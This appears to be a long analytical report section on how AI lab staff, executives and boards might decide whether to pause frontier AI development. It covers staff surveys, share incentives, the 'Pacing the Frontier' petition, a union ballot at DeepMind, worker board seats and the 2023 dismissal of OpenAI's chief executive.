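Experienced developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

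The slowdown result is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025. When METR later repeated the experiment, the results pointed towards a speed-up, but METR thought them unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The original experiment is still relevant because skilled developers misjudged work they had just finished, believing that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

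METR cited its trials when it criticised the survey about Opus 4.6. It especially doubted that staff who hadn't used a model for long could judge what somebody might get out of it with better tools. Anthropic saw a similar problem in the first weeks of Mythos Preview, when staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Each turned out to be smaller than they had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

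These mistakes can bias a lab's decision in either direction. If staff overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, the lab will think the threshold is nearer than it is and take precautions too early. If a survey's wording leads them to say that a model can't replace anyone, the lab will take precautions too late. Adding a fixed margin to the staff's answers can't correct for both.

### What staff can see

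Employees can still see things that outsiders can't. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company described it publicly. In August, OpenAI started training a model that it said was much more powerful than Astra, the best it had released. Engineers at a lab may spend months with a system while outside experts are still debating the previous one.

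Lab staff also know why a model improved. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by much more than the earlier trend suggested, which could have meant that AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence that AI had not caused the jump, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would help competitors.

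The same goes for Anthropic's internal measures of how much AI is speeding up research. The company has published a few but withholds others for competitive reasons. Staff could use this evidence when they vote without revealing it, which is perhaps the best argument for asking them.

Employees know very different things about the same model, depending on whether they maintain servers or direct teams of AI agents all day. Anthropic used to survey mainly the employees who used its models most. For Opus 4.6 it deliberately included people from infrastructure and general research, and their estimates of AI's benefits were more modest than those in earlier surveys. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but that people who seldom use a model can't have an informed opinion of it. A ballot of all staff would give everyone an equal vote, regardless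 of how much they knew.

Secrecy inside a company could widen these differences, since many employees may see only the public version of a risk report. If only a small team knows why a model improved, most voters will have to rely on that team's opinion, and their votes will add little to it.

### Shares in the company

Many lab employees own shares in their company or have a right to receive them, so a decision to stop could cost them money. The sums have grown quickly. In September 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a value of more than $1 trillion.

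An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million if a pause cut the company's value by a fifth. But in a ballot of thousands, a single vote might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result, so voting to stop would cost the employee about $1,000 on average. Few people would deliberately misjudge a threat to the whole world for that amount, though they might do so without realising it.

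The money is more likely to affect staff's judgement by shaping what they believe. Someone who has expected for years to become rich may find the arguments for continuing a little more convincing, without ever calculating what they stand to gain. Colleagues with similar shares will tend to lean the same way, so neither adding voters nor making the ballot secret would remove the bias.

Staff who own shares in their lab have some reason to want it to be careful, because an accident could destroy the company's value. But their interests as shareholders differ from the public's when a disaster would mostly hurt other people, or when a pause would help a competitor. A lab could reduce this problem by letting staff sell their shares before a vote, or by giving more weight to the votes of people who own little. The second method needs care, because newer and more junior employees probably own the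 least and may also know the least.

### Who joins, and who leaves

On 7 September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

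If Coxon is right about Anthropic, its employees share the strategic belief that it is better to build AI than to leave it to others, but they are not unusually relaxed about the danger. People who fear AI may join a lab because they want somebody careful to build it. The shared belief bears directly on whether to pause, and somebody who rejected it would probably not have applied. A vote by Anthropic's staff would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the belief is true, even if every voter judged the risk accurately.

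Resignations can strengthen this effect. Suppose 500 of a lab's employees would vote to stop and 500 to continue. Each year, 20% of those who would vote to stop leave in frustration, and 10% of the others leave for ordinary reasons. After two years, 320 of the original staff would vote to stop and 405 to continue. Support for stopping has fallen from 50% to 44%, although nobody has changed their mind. New employees could restore the balance, but only if people who want the lab to stop still apply to work there.

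Coxon urged other researchers to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Their choice matters for a future staff vote. Someone who resigns may influence the public, but gives up both the vote and the access that made it valuable.

### Speaking up

People may also hesitate to say what they think. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 was evidently not anonymous to the people running it, since they knew which five employees to contact. Someone who expects to have to discuss an unwelcome answer may give a different one. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists revealed them, and the law and the labs' own policies now give staff more protection.

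Several people at Anthropic have nevertheless spoken openly. Nolan reports that after Coxon resigned, two current employees publicly backed some of Coxon's statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team and was speaking in a personal capacity, said that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

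If money and ambition were the main influences, one would expect the opposite, since senior people usually have the most shares and the most power to lose. Hubinger's figure is also higher than the 5% that the typical AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey, though that survey asked about a broader outcome over a longer period. This suggests that working at a lab doesn't necessarily make people complacent, and may make them more worried.

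However, Marks was giving an impression, and nobody has published figures that would test it. If senior staff are more worried, it may be because they have seen more evidence. Or they may have joined early, when few people except those already worried about AI wanted to work on its safety, and stayed worried. Their concern would give others a reason to change their minds only in the first case. A lab could find out which explanation is right by asking new employees to estimate the risk and asking them again each year.

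We also can't infer how people would vote from how concerned they are. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee could put the risk of extinction at 10% and vote to continue, believing that it would be 15% if a rival built the technology first. A colleague with the same estimate might expect rivals to slow down too, and vote to stop. A useful survey would therefore have separate questions about the risk if the lab continues, if it stops alone and if all labs stop, and managers wouldn't be able to trace answers to individuals.

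## What have staff petitions and ballots achieved?

Staff at AI companies have sometimes changed a policy by signing an open letter, but their employers later reversed some of those changes. No frontier lab is known to have put a major safety decision to a staff vote. The closest evidence comes from open letters, a union ballot at Google DeepMind, and studies of ordinary firms whose workers elect some of the directors. An open letter is a weak substitute for a vote because people choose whether to take part and can't use it to register opposition.

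### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

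Any such tools would have to show that everyone had slowed down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and apply to every company at once. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control.

The statement does not call for any lab to slow down now. It doesn't specify a speed limit, a date, a warning sign that should trigger a slowdown, or who would decide to use the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote separately that democratic processes, not individual labs, should set the pace of progress. Signing the statement was therefore not a vote for a pause, much less for letting staff decide.

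### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 at the start of August, and the total later reached 1,386. More than four fifths of the signatories had signed by the end of the first day. The statement was circulating before it was published, so the total mostly reflects how many people the organisers reached in private.

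Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, signed too. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI division was the one obvious absence. The list also included recruiters, sales staff and a network engineer, according to a copy saved on launch day by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub.

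That evening Andrew Trask, who founded the non-profit OpenMined, compared the signatures with the number of people who named each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprinted the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff, by LinkedIn's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
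| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These percentages are rough because LinkedIn counts anyone who says they work at a company, which can include former staff and contractors, and misses staff without a profile. The true share at DeepMind is probably lower than 1.9%, because most signatories in the Google row gave their employer only as "Google" and at least one worked in the company's cloud business, while the staff figure is far too small to cover all of Google.

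The percentages also count people who sell models along with those who build them. Suppose 2,000 of Anthropic's staff were technical and 400 of them signed. Then 20% of technical staff would have signed, twice the headline figure. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about seniority, noting that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

### What a signature measures

Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, but may also have been on holiday, never seen the letter, disliked one phrase or preferred not to have their name on a public list. If only people who agree with a letter sign it, then:

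share who sign = share who agree × share of those who agree who sign

The 9.8% of Anthropic staff who signed the petition don't tell us how many agreed with it. Perhaps 98% of staff agreed and a tenth of them signed, or 20% agreed and about half of them signed. A ballot could distinguish these cases because it would count the "no" votes and show how many people abstained.

Comparing companies is just as difficult. The share of staff who signed was 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at DeepMind, but 60% could have agreed at both companies if about 16% of those who agreed signed at Anthropic and about 3% at DeepMind. That difference would not be surprising, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so junior employees there who added their names were agreeing with their boss.

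Organisers also choose their words to attract signatures. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, admires how its organisers did this. They asked for preparation rather than action, used "pacing" where earlier campaigns used "pause" or "shutdown", and never spelled out the threat of extinction. People could therefore sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, objected to the same features in a commentary that Mowshowitz quotes. Soares thought that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while many signatories meant AI systems that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice.

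The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says that the signatories don't agree with one another, and their published comments show this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Sutskever wrote that such measures would work only if countries carried them out together and did it well, since a bad version could make things worse. These three might well have voted differently on a ballot about pausing next month.

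The factual part of the letter is also ambiguous. It says only that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research. A signatory could agree that the companies believe this and still think they are wrong. Mowshowitz nevertheless takes the letter as proof that many lab staff, who are well placed to say how close their companies are, expect this automation soon.

The signatures were not independent either, so 1,386 of them are weaker evidence than 1,386 separate judgements. The website lists the most prominent people first, so anyone deciding whether to sign could see that several chief scientists already had. According to akrolsmir's copy, nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) kept their names off the public list. These people did not sign to be seen, although colleagues may still have persuaded them. Nobody knows how often signatories copied one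 another, but copying makes a group less informative than its size suggests, as in Karge's model of opinion leaders.

The companies influenced the letter too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists the day after the letter was published that his company had helped shape its wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed it. In early June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. This makes it hard to argue that staff pushed reluctant managers into this position. The signatories asked for help from the government and nothing from their employers, so the companies could support the letter without giving up much.

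### Finding out that others agree

A petition can be useful even if it measures opinion badly. It shows that at least a certain number of people hold a view, and that may change what others are willing to say.

Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 researchers privately think the company should prepare to slow down, but each will say so only after 200 colleagues have. Nobody goes first, so all 600 stay silent, and everyone concludes that hardly anyone is worried. If an organiser quietly collects 200 names and publishes them at once, the other 400 can speak too. Everyone then knows what their colleagues think, and knows that the others know it too, even though no one has changed their mind about AI. Social scientists call this shared awareness common knowledge.

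John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He urged labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Common knowledge matters most between companies, because each lab says it can't slow down alone and so needs some sign that its rivals would slow down too. A letter signed by the leaders of several labs is a public sign of this. Private conversations between rivals would be harder to trust and might look like collusion.

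Some observers revised their expectations. Mowshowitz had not thought a letter like this could win so much support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, published more hopeful probabilities for how the world will handle AI, largely in response to the letter, but stressed that they were guesses.

A vague text limits this benefit. A manager at Google who read the letter could be confident that many people at OpenAI wanted the option of slowing down, but couldn't tell what would make them use it or how far they would be willing to slow down.

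### What followed in the companies and in Washington

The labs' leaders went further than the petition within seven weeks. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay or its general direction within nine hours. Musk's support was notable because SpaceX's AI division had been absent from the petition.

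One concrete promise came out of this, about outside evaluators, whom the petition had not mentioned. Without waiting for other labs, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them offices, badges and company laptops so that they could monitor safety from inside. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Other events could explain the leaders' change of tone. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before the petition appeared, and ABC News links the chief executives' agreement to the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Coxon signed the petition in July and resigned in September, and the resignation seems to have drawn a quicker response than the 1,386 signatures. But the petition had already made it easier for the leaders to agree with one another in public, so the petition and the resignation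 may both have contributed.

The petition asked only the government to act, and the government responded much less favourably. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), President Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation and said it felt "a little bit like a Trojan horse". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that refusing would show people they only wanted rules that suited them.

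On 29 September, Trump and company leaders signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. The plan makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. That is nearly the opposite of the petition's argument that companies can't manage the pace separately.

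That same day, the Senate declined to act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner to create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and require labs to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected that it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power. Even this bill contained no international mechanism for pacing.

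By then the leaders' agreement had also led to a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The case shows why the petitioners turned to the government. Rival companies that agree to produce less, or more slowly, risk breaking competition law, but a government could permit the agreement or impose the same limit on all of them.

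Two months after the petition was published, the largest labs supported it, but its signatories had not got what they asked for. The petition had helped make pacing a respectable position for a chief executive, which has some value because people can't coordinate on an idea they are embarrassed to mention.

### Other letters, and how long their results lasted

Most earlier letters from AI staff made demands of their own employers. The results varied, and the number of signatures is a poor guide to which letters succeeded.

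| Letter | Signatories | Demand | What happened | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | About 4,000 staff | Leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and never build technology for war | Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons | For almost seven years. Google dropped the promise in February 2025 |
| "Right to warn", 2024 | 13 current and former staff of several labs, six of them anonymous | Freedom to criticise a company over risk, and protection from retaliation | OpenAI had just dropped its strictest terms; California later protected some kinds of report by law | Yes, though the law covers less than the letter asked for |
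| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI | That both companies refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance at home or for killing without human oversight | OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, and said that it contained limits | The companies never formed a common front |
| Google letter on classified work, April 2026 | About 600 staff | That Google refuse classified military work | Google reportedly agreed to such work within days | There was no concession to keep |
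| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 staff of several labs | That the US government support international tools for pacing | Two labs endorsed it; the White House chose self-regulation | Too early to say |

The Maven letter is the clearest success. About a dozen people resigned over the project, when few engineers had their skills and other companies were keen to hire them. The contract was small by Google's standards, reportedly about $9 million at first, so giving it up did Google less harm than losing more staff would have. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, so the signatories had much less effect on what the military could do than on what Google did.

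A company keeps a promise made to satisfy its staff only while they can harm the company for breaking it. By 2025 Google's staff had less leverage. Military work had become more valuable, and competitors were taking it. Google had also dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with Israel, which showed that it would punish disruptive protest. In 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its AI principles without asking the people who had campaigned for the ban.

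The "right to warn" letter had the fewest signatures but perhaps the most lasting result. The Hill reports that it asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk and to support "a culture of open criticism". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that it also demanded protection from retaliation. Legislators could write these individual rights into a statute, which companies can't repeal when their priorities change. The letter may not deserve all the credit, because journalists had already embarrassed OpenAI into changing its exit agreements, and California's law followed more than a year of wider argument about AI safety.

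The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" tried to help employees at rival AI labs coordinate by showing where they stood. The Pentagon was negotiating with several labs after Anthropic rejected its terms, and the signatories believed that officials were exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that this could succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand". The letter showed where hundreds of employees stood, but they were not the ones negotiating, and OpenAI's leaders reached a deal anyway. Common knowledge among staff changes a company's decision only if the staff are ready to act on it or the leaders already want to agree.

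Because these letters are famous, they probably make petitions look more effective than they are. TIME reported in August 2024 that about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, had signed an internal letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts. They received no meaningful reply. There must be many more such letters that journalists never saw.

### The union ballot at DeepMind

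Some of DeepMind's British staff then turned to a union. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 people in London were trying to organise with the Communication Workers Union. The union held a ballot in spring 2026, and 98% reportedly voted to seek recognition. The campaigners wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

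The 98% refers to the union's members at DeepMind, not all its staff, so it means little without the turnout and the size of the workforce. People who join a union during a campaign over military contracts mostly agree with the campaign already, which makes a lopsided result unsurprising. If the union still had about 300 members and all of them voted, 98% would be 294 people, or about 15% of DeepMind's roughly 2,000 staff in Britain. If half the members voted, it would be about 7%.

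In Britain, when an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an official body that may order a ballot of the whole group of workers. For many years, to win the ballot, the union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of everyone entitled to vote. By that older standard, 294 supporters among 2,000 staff would have fallen far short of the 800 needed.

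Members were choosing who should speak for them, so this vote didn't judge a safety question either. Recognition would normally oblige Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but would not force it to negotiate over who buys its models. Recognition would help safety indirectly, because a recognised union has officials whom the company can't easily dismiss and a regular meeting at which to raise objections.

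### What happens when workers elect directors

Several European countries go further and give employees seats on company boards. Economists have studied the results, sometimes with research designs close to an experiment.

Until August 1994, Germany required even small stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The government then abolished the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compared corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after. The two groups were otherwise alike, so later differences probably came from the worker directors. As a check, the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

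The study found no increase in wages at firms with worker directors relative to other firms, and no clear effect on profits. These firms invested more, and some estimates put their stock of buildings and machinery at least 40% above the others'. They also outsourced less of their work. Many economists had expected worker directors to push up wages and scare off investors.

Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms above and below that size, before and after the law. Workers were no less likely to quit, although having a say in decisions is supposed to give unhappy workers an alternative to leaving. Pay, health and job security improved slightly at most. Productivity and firms' chances of survival rose a little. In interviews and surveys, people described the arrangement mainly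 as a way to share information, not as a source of power.

These studies answer the objection that giving lab staff a formal role would ruin the company, but they provide much less support for the idea that staff would make the company safer. In both countries the workers held a minority of the seats, so the owners could outvote them. The economists also measured outcomes such as wages and investment, which are far removed from deciding whether to hand research over to AI systems. Data from a few hundred ordinary firms can show an average effect on investment, but not how a board would handle a danger that none of those firms has faced.

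The German result suggests that giving staff seats on a lab's board might not slow AI development. If worker directors favour investment because growth makes jobs more secure, staff-elected directors at a lab might vote for more data centres and faster training. Lab employees often own shares as well, which would strengthen that incentive.

Worker directors' access to information does carry over to AI labs. Worker directors see confidential papers and can question managers before a decision, while petitioners usually learn about it afterwards. A lab could give staff one or two elected seats on the committee that receives its unredacted risk reports. Those members would rarely win a vote, but they could make sure the committee heard objections that middle managers had filtered out. The Finnish interviews support expecting a benefit of about that size.

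### Stopping work together

Staff have power because labs need their labour, though a petition only implies that they might withdraw it. That was why Google gave way over Maven, and why OpenAI's directors had so few options in November 2023, when almost all the company's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. Organisers at DeepMind have reportedly discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep coming to work but stop doing anything that would substantially improve Google's models.

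A researcher who stops work alone achieves little and may lose their job. A conditional pledge reduces that risk. Each researcher promises, in confidence, to stop a certain kind of work if a certain number of others promise the same. Below that number, nobody has to stop and the names stay secret. Once it is reached, the pledge takes effect for everyone at once. If the pledge also required enough people at each leading lab, no company would fall behind by losing its researchers first. *Pacing the Frontier* asks governments to solve this problem, and staff could in principle attack it themselves.

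Some people who pledge to stop work will back out when the moment comes. If a stoppage needs 400 participants and a tenth of those who pledge back out, the organisers need about 445 pledges. Someone trustworthy has to hold the names and confirm that they belong to real employees. The pledge must also state its trigger precisely, because people who signed a vague text will disagree about whether the time has come, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* probably would.

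American labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, but it may give less protection to a stoppage over what a company builds. It gives very little protection to managers, who include many of the most valuable researchers at a lab.

A pledge also records only the votes to stop. If 400 of 2,000 researchers could halt a training run, they could do so even when the other 1,600 had good reasons to think them mistaken. Their power would come from being hard to replace, which doesn't make them right about the risk. Letting them decide may be acceptable if stopping by mistake delays work by a few weeks and continuing by mistake could be catastrophic. It is much harder to defend if the pause is long and lets a less careful company take the lead.

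This power may not last. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios. If people do all of a lab's research and 30% of them stop work, the lab loses 30% of its research labour. If AI systems do 90% of the work, the same stoppage removes only 3%. The loss could be larger if other work depends on the tasks left to people, such as choosing experiments or approving a training run. But a model that crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research could replace all of the company's research staff. Employees who want to use their scarcity to influence the company's decision about such a model will have to do so before the company makes it.

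## How have chief executives and boards used their power to stop?

Leaders of frontier labs have mostly used their power to stop to impose short, partial delays. In 2026 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models, postponed training runs and called on the whole industry to slow down, but neither company stopped building more capable models. OpenAI's directors made the most drastic use of a board's power in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days.

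### The case for leaders

Most people at a lab have only part of the information relevant to a decision. A safety tester knows how a model behaved in an experiment, a finance director knows what a delay would cost, and a policy adviser knows what a government is likely to do. A chief executive can question all three before deciding.

Leaders can also act before a staff vote could begin. Immediately after its security incident in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

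*Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) models a committee whose members make proposals, which take no time, and hold discussions, which take time but let them verify what others say. The paper argues for having a leader make the final decision instead of taking a majority vote, even though this favours one member over the others.

A chief executive can also be held accountable for a decision in ways that a thousand voters can't. A board can dismiss an executive who took a reckless risk, and a court can question that executive under oath. This advantage depends on whether the board can make a dismissal last.

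### When to delegate to someone with a bias

A chief executive usually knows more than the board, but may also want to launch sooner than the board would. The board can let the chief executive decide, or it can ask for advice and make the decision itself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the board's uncertainty. A biased chief executive has a reason to distort the advice, and the board can lose more by relying on that advice than by accepting a slightly biased decision.

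Suppose a board must decide how long to delay a model. The right delay is somewhere between 50 and 150 days, and the board thinks every length in that range is equally likely. The chief executive knows the right figure but always wants a delay ten days shorter. If the board lets the chief executive decide, the delay will be ten days too short.

If the board asks for the right delay and believes the answer, the executive will name a figure 10 days too low. A board that expects this will add 10 days, so the executive will subtract 20, and so on, until exact figures mean nothing. The executive can still give a believable rough answer. Suppose the only answers are "up to 120 days" and "more than 120 days", and the board responds by choosing the middle of the range, 85 or 135 days. When the right delay is exactly 120 days, the executive wants 110, which is 25 days from either choice, so the executive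 gains nothing by lying. At any other length, the honest answer gives the executive a better result.

The right delay falls in the first range 70% of the time and in the second 30% of the time. When every value in a range is equally likely, the average squared distance from its middle is its length squared, divided by 12. The board's typical error, meaning the square root of its average squared error, is therefore:

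√(0.7 × 70²/12 + 0.3 × 30²/12) ≈ 18 days

That is almost twice the error from delegating. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of bias.

| How much shorter a delay the executive wants | Typical error if the board delegates | If it asks for advice | If it decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 days | 13 days | 29 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | 18 days | 29 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | 25 days | 29 days |
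| 30 days | 30 days | 29 days | 29 days |

In the last row, the executive's interests differ so much from the board's that the board can't believe anything the executive says. The board does slightly better by choosing 100 days and accepting that it will often be wrong.

In these figures, a delay that is too long counts as just as bad as one that is too short. For a dangerous model, one that is too short is probably worse. If it does nine times as much harm as a delay that is too long by the same amount, a board deciding alone should choose 125 days. Delegating is then better only if the executive's bias is below about 14 days, instead of 29.

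Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the board worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An executive who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever the directors will accept, even if the evidence supports a different choice. This is a problem for AI labs, because a veto is the main power that most of their boards have over safety. A veto is easier to defend when a company would keep most of the profit from a launch and people outside it would suffer most of the damage, since the conflict may then be extreme.

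Delegating to the executive has less of an advantage when the only question is whether to go ahead. If an uninformed board can only accept or reject a plan, the executive can usefully recommend only one or the other, and a board that follows the recommendation gets the same result as if it had delegated the decision. A more biased executive will still get more bad plans accepted.

The board also needs to know roughly how large the bias is. By late 2023, OpenAI's directors no longer trusted what their chief executive told them.

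### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The outside directors owned no shares in OpenAI, and their legal duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity.

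More details emerged in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. According to Newsday, Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns, and that the directors were reacting to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Robertson and Lopatto report in The Verge that the pattern included problems with "honesty and candor". Toner had learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT existed. She said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

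Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an earlier deposition for the same lawsuit, he described sending the outside directors a 52-page memo based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also said the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

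Murati briefly ran OpenAI after the board dismissed Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that Altman was at times deceptive and would tell one person the opposite of what he had told another. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the jury also saw a recorded deposition from McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) lists Altman's resistance to the directors' oversight among their complaints.

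Altman disputed this. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings", that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and that the directors had handled his removal badly. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose for money, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

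Within days, on Monday 20 November, staff published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and bring Altman back. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which they said had offered jobs to all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. By the following Wednesday OpenAI had announced Altman's return and a new board. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed.

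Many of the signatories had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal threatened a planned sale of staff shares to investors that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Colleagues could also see who had signed, unlike in a secret ballot. Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign, and Toner has said that some people feared retaliation if they opposed Altman and he came back.

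### Did the staff correct a mistake or remove a safeguard?

On one reading, the staff corrected a poor decision. The directors gave no detailed reasons for the dismissal, even to employees who asked, and within three days the company had its second interim chief executive. People who worked with Altman every day knew things about him that three part-time directors could not. In 2024, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

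On the other reading, the staff removed a safeguard. OpenAI had put a charity in charge so that people without a financial interest could overrule those who had one. When the directors used that power, employees with shares to sell forced them out. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could sometimes be true for a charity whose purpose is to protect humanity from dangerous AI.

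The directors may have been right to distrust Altman and still have handled the dismissal so badly that almost no staff would support them. The 700 signatures can't settle whether the directors were right, because loyalty, money, peer pressure and honest disagreement all pushed staff towards signing. Under the jury theorems, signatures with so many shared influences may count as evidence for no more than a few independent opinions would.

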